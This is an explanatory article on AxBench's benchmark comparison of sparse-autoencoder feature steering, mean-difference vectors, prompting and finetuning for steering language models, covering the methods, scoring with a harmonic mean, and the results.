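# Benchmark comparisons of sparse-autoencoder feature steering with mean-difference vectors and prompting

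## Three ways to push a model towards a concept

Steering a language model means pushing its output towards a chosen concept or behaviour while it generates text, without retraining it for each use. The obvious way is to put an instruction in the prompt. Researchers also steer models by altering the numbers a model computes between reading a text and producing the next word. They can work out what to alter by comparing example texts, or they can take it from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks those numbers down into thousands or millions of candidate concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared all of these methods, and people have argued about the results ever since.

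Suppose someone wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer, whatever the question.

### Adding a vector inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called its activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass this list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. The running total at each token is called the residual stream, a description that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) helped make standard. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the list has 1,600 numbers, so the residual stream at each token is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space.

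Most steering rests on a hypothesis about that space, namely that a model represents a concept as a direction in it. If there is a bridge direction w, text about the bridge shifts the stream along w, and an experimenter can imitate the shift by hand. At one chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the vector h with

h + αw

where the number α sets the strength of the push. The later layers receive the altered vector and carry on as usual. The model's weights stay as they were.

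Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, got this to work with a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they added the difference to the model's activations on a sentence about going up to a friend, the model continued the sentence by talking about an episode of "Wedding Season". In a test on GPT-2 XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words when a wedding vector was added at the layer where it worked best, compared with about 2% without the vector.

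### Mean-difference vectors

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy direction, because two prompts differ in all sorts of ways. The usual remedy is to average over many texts. The experimenter collects texts that mention the bridge and texts that do not, records the stream at one layer for both groups, and subtracts:

w = (average h on texts with the concept) − (average h on texts without it)

Wu and colleagues call this method DiffMean, short for difference in means.

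In a stream with only two numbers, three texts about the bridge might give (5, 2), (6, 3) and (7, 4), and three other texts (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4). The averages are (6, 3) and (2, 3), so their difference, w, is (4, 0). The second number, which might track how formal the writing is, varies within each group but has the same average in both, so it cancels out. Wu and colleagues then rescale w to length one, which here gives (1, 0). Adding this vector with α = 3 to a new state (2, 5) gives (5, 5). The first number is now within the range of the bridge texts, and the second is unchanged.

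The cancellation works only if the two groups are alike in everything else. If the bridge texts all came from travel guides and the second number tracked travel writing, the texts might give (5, 4), (6, 5) and (7, 6), which average to (6, 5). Then w would be (4, 2), and adding it would push the model towards guidebook prose as well as the bridge. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) guarded against this in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by using hundreds of closely matched pairs. Both texts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, with one letter standing for the behaviour they wanted and the other for its opposite.

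A classifier trained to separate the two groups also gives a direction to steer along, but *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which Wu and colleagues cite for the mean-difference method, explains why that direction can miss the concept. If the texts also vary along another feature whose direction is not at right angles to the wanted one, logistic regression, a standard classifier, can settle on a tilted direction that separates the groups well but is no longer the direction of the concept. The line from one mean to the other does not have this fault. In the paper's experiments with true and false statements, mean-difference directions classified about as accurately as trained ones and had more causal influence on the model's output. The method has barely changed since then, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses the same average and the same addition.

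### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

Computing a mean-difference vector requires a concept that somebody has already named, while an SAE is trained on activations alone. A space with a few thousand dimensions has room for far more than a few thousand nearly perpendicular directions, so a model may store many more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. Training an SAE is an attempt to recover those directions as a dictionary.

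Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and each feature i has an encoder direction eᵢ, which detects it, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which writes it back. For an activation vector x, the two halves of the network compute

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

To compute a feature's activation, the encoder takes the dot product of x and eᵢ, adds a learned constant bᵢ, and replaces any negative result with zero (the ReLU function). In the two-number stream above, a bridge feature with encoder direction (1, 0) and constant −3 would have an activation of 3 on the average bridge text, (6, 3), and 0 on the average of the others, (2, 3). The decoder then rebuilds x by adding up the decoder directions, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus a learned constant vector c.

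Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following as small as possible, on average, over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes each active feature according to its size, which favors describing each activation with few features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. No human specifies what the concepts should be. AxBench uses Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models that follow a variant of this design. They set a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold, and their training penalizes the number of active features instead of their size.

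Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features miss a good part of what the model computes. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

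To steer with a feature, one sets w to its decoder direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, explain why the decoder is the natural choice: the encoder's job is to tell cases apart, so its direction can contain anything that helps with that, while the decoder has to produce the activation itself. In AxBench's main experiments an SAE feature and a mean-difference vector thus enter the model through the same addition, h + αw, and differ only in where w came from. (Templeton and colleagues used a variant, clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value.)

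Training doesn't name the features, which makes it hard to find the right one among millions. Researchers therefore collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and have a language model write a feature label, a short description of what those texts share. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini wrote most of the labels for the features in AxBench. In the largest Claude dictionary, feature 31,164,353 represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations come almost entirely from mentions of the bridge, in Japanese, Russian and Greek as well as English, and its weaker ones come from similar bridges and other monuments.

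A label of this kind describes what activates a feature. Steering depends on how the output changes when someone activates the feature artificially, and the labelling procedure doesn't test this. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something yet have no function in the model. Anyone who picks a feature by its label is therefore assuming that its effect on the output matches what activates it.

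### Prompt steering

Prompt steering places an instruction before the user's request. For the bridge, it could be as short as "Work a reference to the Golden Gate Bridge into every answer, even where it is off the topic." In AxBench, GPT-4o mini writes the instruction. It is given the concept's name and asked for a prompt that will make another model mention the concept, whether or not it is relevant, and it may include a few worked examples. The experimenters put this prompt before each question and do not edit the model's activations directly.

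The methods make quite different demands on whoever uses them.

| Method | Needed once | Needed for each concept | Access to activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | An SAE trained on that model and layer, with labelled features | A feature whose label fits | Yes |
| Mean-difference vector | Nothing | Example texts with and without the concept | Yes |
| Prompt | A model that follows instructions | A sentence or a short paragraph | No |

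Mean-difference vectors take little compute because the method only runs the model forwards and trains nothing. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor for each of theirs. An SAE needs nearly all of its compute before anyone steers with it, and the same dictionary can then be used for every concept it contains. It may also contain concepts that no one would have thought to write examples for, which Templeton and colleagues expected to be the main value of features for steering.

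### Why features looked like the precise tool

If each feature stands for one concept, turning up one feature should change one thing. Early evidence fitted this idea fairly well. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand texts for each of several features on how well they matched the feature's description, and the texts that strongly activated a feature matched closely. The causal tests were more striking. One feature responded to functions that add numbers. When it was clamped to five times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet read a short program that multiplied 1 by 2, gave the output as 3, and explained that the function returned a sum. When a Golden Gate Bridge feature was clamped to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

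In May 2024, Anthropic put a model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The blogger Simon Willison reports in *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) that he asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic's own post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, contrasts feature steering with prompting and finetuning (further training on extra data), and calls it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, published that October, says that examples like the bridge had led its researchers to hypothesise that feature steering was a promising approach.

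The demonstration showed that the feature had a strong and recognisable effect. It is weaker evidence of precise control, since the steered model offered the name of a bridge for a pelican. It also did not show that features steer better than directions that take less work to find. Templeton and colleagues tested this informally in seven cases where feature steering had already worked. For each case, they built a mean-difference vector from a handful of examples and tuned its strength by hand. In two cases the vector steered about as well as the feature; in the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and errors in code, only the feature was useful. This is limited evidence that features are better, because the feature was already known to work in these cases and the vectors were built from very few examples. The researchers warned that other methods might do as well or better with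 more data, and left a rigorous comparison to later work.

### More of the concept, worse text

Each of these experiments required choosing a steering strength. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to push a feature beyond any value it took in the SAE's training data to get an interesting effect. At around a hundred times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. The useful range lay between these levels and differed from feature to feature. Mean-difference vectors behave in the same way. Panickssery and colleagues tried a wide range of multipliers on open-ended questions, saw the writing deteriorate at the high end, and kept to smaller ones.

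The two-number stream shows roughly why. Most transformers rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. In the state (2, 5), the second number is about 93% of the vector's length. A push of 3 along (1, 0) changes the state to (5, 5) and lowers that share to 71%. A push of 50 changes it to (52, 5) and lowers the share to below 10%. The later layers then receive almost none of what the second number carried, perhaps the subject of the question or the grammar of the half-finished sentence.

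Steering can damage a model's answer well before the text turns to gibberish. Wu and colleagues print a sample in which Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, has to explain natural selection while they steer it with an SAE feature labelled as positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The reply is fluent and cheerful, but it says that natural selection "was a resounding success!" and praises the number of participants. It expresses the concept, but little of the explanation remains. Weaker steering would have preserved more of the biology but made the reply less cheerful.

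A prompt can be worded more or less insistently, but it has no α to increase until the text breaks down. With both kinds of vector, a poor choice of α can make a good direction look useless, because the model either never mentions the bridge or writes about nothing else. A fair comparison therefore requires searching for a good α for each vector, and scoring the concept's presence and the answer's quality together.

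## How AxBench sets up and scores the contest

In AxBench, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Wu and colleagues try each vector at 14 strengths on each concept. A language model grades the steered replies for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. AxBench also tests concept detection, where a method has to tell whether a text contains a given concept. The dispute over SAEs and steering is about the steering test.

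### Concepts taken from feature labels

AxBench takes its concepts from the labels of SAE features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing published SAEs. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels from its Gemma Scope lists for each of four sites, a site being one layer of one model. The sites are layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. Both models are instruction-tuned, meaning Google trained them to answer requests. The resulting dataset is called Concept500.

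Many of these concepts are much odder than a bridge. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which tests a newer steering method on AxBench concepts, quotes three: "numbers and their related formatting in data representation", "numerical references or identifiers" and "phrases indicating time indicators or duration". Others concern code, mathematics, punctuation or function words. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) left punctuation and function words out of its human-rater study because a reply successfully steered towards such a concept looks just like a damaged one.

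Using labels as concepts helps the SAE because its dictionary always has a feature with the right label, but it also makes the SAE's score depend on the quality of those labels. Suppose a feature is labeled "time indicators" but actually pushes the model towards legal boilerplate. The judge grades the reply against the label, so the SAE scores zero on this concept. The mistake doesn't affect a mean-difference vector for the same concept, because that vector is computed from texts written to fit the label.

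The two Gemma-2-2B sites have a further mismatch because Google trained their SAEs on the base model, while AxBench applies them to the instruction-tuned one.

### The training examples

Methods that learn from examples get 144 texts per concept, 72 with the concept and 72 without it. To make the texts with the concept, GPT-4o mini first classifies the concept as belonging to ordinary text, code or mathematics. Wu and colleagues then draw instructions of that kind from a pool, and GPT-4o mini writes an answer to each that incorporates the concept. The other 72 are ordinary answers to instructions of all three kinds, and the same set is used for every concept. This keeps the data cheap, at less than one cent per concept according to the project's code page, also by Wu and colleagues.

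The shared set can cause DiffMean's vector to pick up more than the concept. If the concept comes from programming, all 72 texts with the concept are responses to coding instructions, while most of the others have nothing to do with code. The difference between the averages then contains a general push towards code as well as the concept, as the bridge vector in the earlier example picked up guidebook prose. AxBench's DiffMean is therefore a fairly rough version of the method, and closely matched pairs like those of Panickssery and colleagues might improve it.

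### The contestants

The paper's framework includes twelve steering methods. The first eight in the table each produce a single direction w, which can be added to the model's hidden representation h to give h + αw.

| Contestant | How it gets its direction, change or text |
|---|---|
| SAE | Takes the decoder direction of the feature with the concept's label |
| SAE-A | Takes the decoder direction of the feature that best separates the training texts |
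| DiffMean | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it |
| PCA (principal component analysis) | Finds the direction along which the texts with the concept vary most |
| LAT (linear artificial tomography) | Pairs activations at random, subtracts within each pair, and applies PCA to the differences |
| Probe | Trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of texts |
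| Supervised steering vector | Trains a direction that makes replies with the concept more probable |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for detection and steering together |
| LoReFT | Trains a small low-rank change to the activations |
| LoRA | Trains a small low-rank change to the weights |
| Full finetuning | Trains all the weights |
| Prompting | Has GPT-4o mini write an instruction |

SAE-A addresses the complaint that most of the methods compared with the SAE get 144 examples while the SAE gets none. Wu and colleagues record each feature's highest activation in each training text, then choose the feature with the best AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen text without it. The choice no longer depends on the feature's label, but it is still based on what activates the feature, not on its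 effect on the output.

PCA subtracts the average of the texts about a concept, which contains what they have in common, so it can pick up whatever else varies among them. In the earlier example of a two-number stream, the three bridge texts were (5, 2), (6, 3) and (7, 4). Subtracting their average, (6, 3), leaves (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). These vary most along the diagonal, so PCA finds (0.71, 0.71) after rescaling, whereas DiffMean found (1, 0).

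A difference that matters more for steering is whether training involves the model's output. DiffMean, PCA, LAT and the probe capture how texts with the concept look inside the model, and nothing in their construction checks what happens to a reply when someone adds the direction. The supervised steering vector is the simplest method that does check. It starts with an arbitrary w, adds it to the activations while the model reads a training reply that contains the concept, and adjusts w until the model assigns that reply a higher probability. (The steering leaderboard on the code page of Wu and colleagues lists no score for this method, although it does list ReFT-r1, which builds on it.)

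The three finetuning methods also train on replies, and they can make more complex changes than adding one fixed vector. LoRA keeps the original weights and learns a correction to them, stored as the product of two thin matrices. In an example from Wu's *On representation steering* (2025), a blog post by the benchmark's lead author, activations have 4,096 numbers and the correction has rank 8, so the two matrices hold 65,536 numbers in total. A full correction to one square weight matrix of that width would need nearly 17 million. LoReFT instead makes a low-rank change to the activations, typically at the tokens of the user's request, and the change depends on the activation it modifies. Full finetuning takes so much compute that Wu and colleagues ran it on only the first 20 concepts.

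### How ReFT-r1 learns its direction

ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation finetuning, is the method that Wu and colleagues propose themselves. It combines a detector with a supervised steering vector, and both use the same direction w. For each token i in a training text, the detector computes

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

which has the same form as the activation of an SAE feature, without the constant. The method then takes the k largest of these values, averages them, and adds w to every token's activation with that average as the strength:

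hᵢ → hᵢ + s w, where s is the mean of the k largest aᵢ

Training chooses w to make the following as small as possible over the training texts:

−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + λ Σ aᵢ

Here x is the instruction and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the reply. The left-hand sum is the standard language-modelling loss, computed with the intervention in place, and it falls when adding w makes the reply more probable. The right-hand sum penalizes any activation on tokens outside the top k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

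For example, suppose a text has five tokens whose dot products with w are 0, 4, 1, 6 and −2. The ReLU turns the −2 into 0. With k = 2, the largest values are 6 and 4, so their mean s is 5, and 5w is added at every token. The only non-zero activation outside the top two is 1, so the penalty is λ.

The language-modelling loss trains w to change the output in the right way, which makes it useful for steering. The penalty keeps w from activating all over the text, so a high activation points to the few tokens where the concept appears, and w can also be used for detection. In effect, ReFT-r1 learns one sparse feature, as an SAE does, but from replies about a named concept and without having to reconstruct anything. At test time the experimenters drop the automatic strength s and steer with h + αw, as for the other directions.

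A dictionary of such directions can be as large as an SAE. Wu and colleagues also trained ReFT-r1 and DiffMean on about 16,000 concepts and released the resulting dictionaries for researchers to use in place of a standard SAE. Each entry has a name from the start, but someone has to supply the list of names.

### A prompt written by another model

The prompts that GPT-4o mini writes for the prompting baseline can be detailed. *Beyond Steering Vector* reproduces a prompt of about 90 words for "numbers and their related formatting in data representation". The prompt tells the model to bring in numerical precision, data types, currency formats and charts even when the answer has nothing to do with numbers, and suggests that an answer about history could discuss how timelines format their dates.

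Gemma has to follow this prompt. Asked to explain how to care for a wooden table, Gemma-2-2B made a comparison with "a number's precise digits" and then gave ordinary cleaning tips. The judge scored this reply 0 for the concept. *Beyond Steering Vector* chose the example to show its own method in a good light, so the example is weak evidence of how often prompting fails, but it does show that a detailed prompt can fail with a small model.

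The same work points out that prompting in this set-up has a hidden dependence on a more capable model for every new concept. Most of the other methods also rely on one, for their training texts or feature labels. But prompting is at a disadvantage to vectors because AxBench runs a search when steering with vectors, while it uses the single prompt that GPT-4o mini returns, without trying several and keeping the best.

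### Choosing the strength

For each concept, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a set of requests that researchers use to compare chat models. The question about the wooden table is one of them. The instructions are unrelated to the concept, so the model must fit the concept into an answer about something else, in at most 128 tokens.

The search covers 14 steering factors. The strength α is the factor times the maximum activation recorded for the direction. If that maximum were 60, a factor of 0.5 would give α = 30 and a factor of 2 would give α = 120. Multiplying by the maximum puts the directions on a roughly common scale, because an α of 30 may be very large for one direction but well within the normal range of another.

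AxBench uses five of the ten instructions to choose the factor. The model answers each of them at all 14 factors, and AxBench picks the factor with the highest average score. The method's result for the concept is its average score at that factor on the other five instructions. Reporting the score from the first five would overstate how well the method works, because the highest of 14 averages is partly due to chance.

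In the original AxBench protocol, Wu and colleagues select a steering factor separately for each concept and method. Jørgensen and Hansen incorrectly describe AxBench as using one value for all features, and give that as a reason for tuning each feature separately in their own experiments. The SAE's low scores therefore can't come from a single strength that suited only some features, but they could still come from a badly placed range of factors or a noisy choice within it.

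Noise is a concern with only five instructions. *Beyond Steering Vector* found that scores for its own method on Gemma-2-2B had a standard deviation of about 0.43 between replies for the same concept, compared with 0.24 between the averages of different concepts. If scores for the vectors in AxBench vary as much, the average of five replies has a standard error of about 0.19, and the search can reliably pick the better of two factors only if their true averages differ by much more than that. The effect should be larger for a direction that works only in a narrow range of strengths than for one that works across a wide range. The final averages are much steadier because each covers 2,500 replies across 500 concepts, but averaging doesn't correct for a poorly chosen factor.

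*Beyond Steering Vector* also objects that choosing a factor for each concept can hide how sensitive a method is to its strength. A method that needs a fresh search for every concept gets the same credit as one that works at a fixed setting. This makes vectors look better on AxBench than they would in everyday use, where few people would want to generate and grade 70 replies before steering towards a new concept.

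Wu and colleagues tuned most of the other training settings on concept detection, so a method that steers best with different settings may steer somewhat worse than it could. This could affect the trained directions but not the SAE, which was trained before AxBench began.

### Three ratings and their harmonic mean

GPT-4o mini grades each reply three times, with a separate prompt for each rating. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points for

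- **concept**: 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is present but minimal or awkward, and 2 if it is a natural part of the reply;
- **instruction**: 0 if the reply is unrelated to the request, 1 if the connection is weak or indirect, and 2 if it is clear;
- **fluency**: 0 for unreadable or repetitive text, 1 for noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 for text that is close to perfect.

According to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, the fluency judge gets only the reply, the instruction judge gets the reply and the instruction, and the concept judge gets the reply and the concept. The instruction rating measures relevance more than quality, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which adapts the same judge prompts, names it accordingly. A reply that gives bad advice about wooden tables can still get full marks for staying on topic.

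The overall score of a reply is the harmonic mean of its ratings for concept (C), instruction (I) and fluency (F):

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

with a score of 0 if any rating is 0. Since each rating has only three values, the score has only five.

| Ratings, in any order | Calculation | Score | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 0 | – | 0 | up to 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 / 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 3 / 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
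| 1, 2, 2 | 3 / 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 3 / 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

The last column shows why an ordinary mean would be a poor choice. An unsteered model will usually answer the question in good English without mentioning the concept. With ratings of (0, 2, 2), its reply would get an ordinary mean of 1.33, the same as a steered reply with ratings of (1, 1, 2). The harmonic mean is 0 for the unsteered reply and 1.2 for the steered one.

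In the wooden table example, the unsteered and prompted Gemma-2-2B both got (0, 2, 1) and so scored 0. The reply from the method in *Beyond Steering Vector* numbered its cleaning steps and quoted a humidity range of 30–50%, and its ratings of (2, 2, 1) gave it 1.5. In all three cases the paper prints, the judge gave the unsteered model only 1 for fluency. Steering that added the concept perfectly and changed nothing else would have scored 1.5 there, so even a method that does no damage cannot always score 2.

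If a reply has full marks for instruction and fluency, raising its concept rating from 0 to 1 lifts the score by 1.5, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only another 0.5. A judge that is slightly too strict about what counts as a trace of the concept can therefore change a result considerably.

AxBench computes the harmonic mean of the ratings for each reply, then averages the results over replies. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) does the same in an evaluation modelled on AxBench. The order matters. Suppose one steered reply talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question, for ratings of (2, 0, 2), while another answers the question but never mentions the bridge, for (0, 2, 2). Both score 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the ratings first would give (1, 1, 2), with a harmonic mean of 1.2. The method would then look fairly successful, even though neither reply both answered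 the question and mentioned the bridge.

Averaging in this order penalizes a method that swings between too little steering and too much. It also means that the overall score cannot be calculated from a method's average ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, because those averages do not show whether the good ratings fell on the same replies.

A reply scores between 1 and 2 if none of its three ratings is zero, and 0 otherwise. If a share p of the replies have no zero, the average score is therefore between p and 2p. An average of 0.2 means that between 80% and 90% of the replies got a zero on at least one rating.

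## What AxBench found

By that measure, most of the replies that AxBench steered with a vector were failures. Wu and colleagues obtained these average overall scores on the scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
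| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

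(Full finetuning is missing because they ran it on only 20 concepts.)

DiffMean's average of 0.239 implies that at least 76% of its replies got a zero on at least one rating. For SAE features the figure is at least 83%, and for prompting it is between 11% and 55%.

### A small gap and a large one

Anyone citing the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", can easily conflate two results. SAE features scored 0.074 below DiffMean, and both scored far below prompting, DiffMean by 0.655 and SAE features by 0.729. If replies with no zero subscore averaged 1.4 under every method, DiffMean produced about five more such replies per hundred than SAE features did, and prompting produced about 47 more than DiffMean.

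AxBench states in its abstract that SAEs "are not competitive" at steering or concept detection. Difference-in-means (DiffMean) came first at concept detection, which is what the abstract praises it for, but it isn't competitive at steering either.

The small gap also depends heavily on the layer. DiffMean led the SAE by 0.120 and 0.131 at the earlier site in each model, but by only 0.027 and 0.018 at the later one. Both methods did worse in the later layers, and DiffMean's score fell much more. The gap of 0.018, at layer 31 of the 9B model, could easily be chance. Each average there covers 2,500 replies, of which roughly one in ten scored above zero, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.012 if the replies are independent. The average gap over all four sites is much too large to be chance.

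Prompting's lead over the trained methods depends on the model. On Gemma-2-2B, LoReFT matched prompting, and ReFT-r1 came within 0.07 of it at layer 10. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting's score rose to about 1.07, while LoReFT improved only slightly and ReFT-r1 got worse. DiffMean and the SAE hardly changed with model size, so they also fell further behind prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since the model's developers trained it to follow instructions.

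Methods that learn from labelled examples did not all beat the SAE, which learns without them. The SAE came third of the eight methods that steer with a single direction. The probe and the supervised steering vector, which both learn from labelled texts, scored below it, as did PCA and LAT. Supervised directions ranked at both the top and the bottom of the group, so the AxBench results support the claim that supervision beats dictionaries only for some kinds of supervision.

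### Win rates against the SAE

Wu and colleagues also compared each method with the SAE concept by concept, counting a tie as half a win, because an average can hide a method that does very well on a few concepts and badly on the rest. In the paper's table, the win rate against the SAE is 58.7% for DiffMean and 81.8% for ReFT-r1, but in the running text the figures are 61.6% and 88.0%. The methods rank in the same order either way, but later papers may quote either pair of figures.

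Ties probably affect the win rate a good deal. Each method's result for a concept is the average of only five replies, and more than four in five replies score zero, so many concepts must end with a zero for both methods. Each of these ties pulls the win rate towards 50%. DiffMean therefore had a win rate above 58.7% on concepts where at least one method scored above zero, though it still lost on a substantial number of them.

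The project's public results page mislabels the steering scores as a "win rate vs. baseline". They are the average overall scores in the table above. A win rate cannot exceed 1, and prompting's entry for the 9B model is 1.075.

### Concept against instruction

Each score in the main table comes from the one steering factor that AxBench chose for each concept. Wu and colleagues also plot a curve for each method that shows its average concept rating against its average instruction rating, with one point for each steering factor.

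At low steering factors, replies were relevant but rarely mentioned the concept. As the factor rose, every method's instruction rating fell. In the earlier layers, the concept rating rose and then fell, presumably because very strong steering damages the text so badly that even the concept is lost. In the later layers, it kept rising more or less throughout, so someone who looked only at the concept rating would keep increasing the factor long after the model had stopped answering the question.

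ReFT-r1's curve lies outside the others, so it achieved the highest concept rating at any given instruction rating. This result doesn't depend on the search for a steering factor, because changing the factor only moves a method along its own curve. ReFT-r1's lead over DiffMean and the SAE is therefore unlikely to come from luckier choices of factor.

A weakness of the curves is that they average each rating separately. They show how much relevance a method loses as the concept becomes more common, but not how often a single reply both contains the concept and stays relevant.

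### Good detectors that steer badly

Concept detection, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance), produced a very different ranking. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, the results page mentioned above, lists the averages for detection and steering in two separate tables. Here they are side by side:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
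| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The top six rows differ by only 0.03 in detection, but their steering scores range from 0.026 to 0.894. Detection is also fairly easy on these texts. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses word counts and no information from inside Gemma, scores 0.914.

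The comparison between SAE and SAE-A is the most informative for the argument about features. Both use the same dictionary, but choosing features by the training texts instead of by their labels raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the concepts therefore have a good detector in the dictionary, often under a different label. But SAE-A's steering score was slightly lower than SAE's at three sites and only 0.003 higher at layer 31 of the 9B model.

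SAE-A should have steered much better than the SAE if feature labels were wrong about which texts activate a feature, and if a feature that detects a concept also steered towards it. It didn't, so at least one of those assumptions is false. Part of the problem may be that the shared set of texts without the concept contains little code. For a programming concept, SAE-A could therefore select a feature that responds to any code, and steering with that feature would produce code but not the specific concept.

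The other assumption is doubtful too. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features closely tied to their input tokens rarely promote matching tokens strongly in the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several steering methods and tasks, that picking the features with the highest statistical scores does not give the best steering.

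The probe has the same problem, even though it uses no dictionary. Its AUROC is almost identical to DiffMean's, but its steering score is less than half as high. The two-number stream from earlier shows how this can happen. The bridge texts were (5, 2), (6, 3) and (7, 4), and the others were (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4). Within each group, the two numbers rise and fall together, so subtracting the second from the first gives 3 for every bridge text and −1 for every other text. The direction (1, −1) therefore detects bridge texts more cleanly than the mean difference (1, 0), which gives values from 5 to 7 for bridge texts and from 1 to 3 for the others.

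It is a worse steering direction than the mean-difference vector, which moved the state (2, 5) to (5, 5). Rescaled to length one, it is about (0.71, −0.71), and adding it to the same state with α = 3 gives (4.1, 2.9). The first number falls short of the bridge range, and the second, which tracked formality, drops needlessly by about two.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, turned this contrast into an experiment. They computed a whole family of directions between a detector and the mean difference:

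w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the two averages, Σ is the within-group covariance, which measures how the numbers vary together, and I is the identity matrix. In the example every entry of Σ is 1, so the formula gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −1). This direction approaches the detector (1, −1) as λ goes to zero and the mean difference (1, 0) as λ grows.

They tested this family on three instruction-tuned models with two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, and compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect, but for sentiment it steered about as well as the mean difference. Their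 directions come from a formula, whereas AxBench trains its probe, and they caution that the results do not automatically carry over to trained probes.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) draws the same distinction using terms from neuroimaging. It calls a probe a filter, which reads a concept, and the mean difference a pattern, which shows how activations move when the concept changes. On the Waterbirds image dataset, results improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter towards the pattern.

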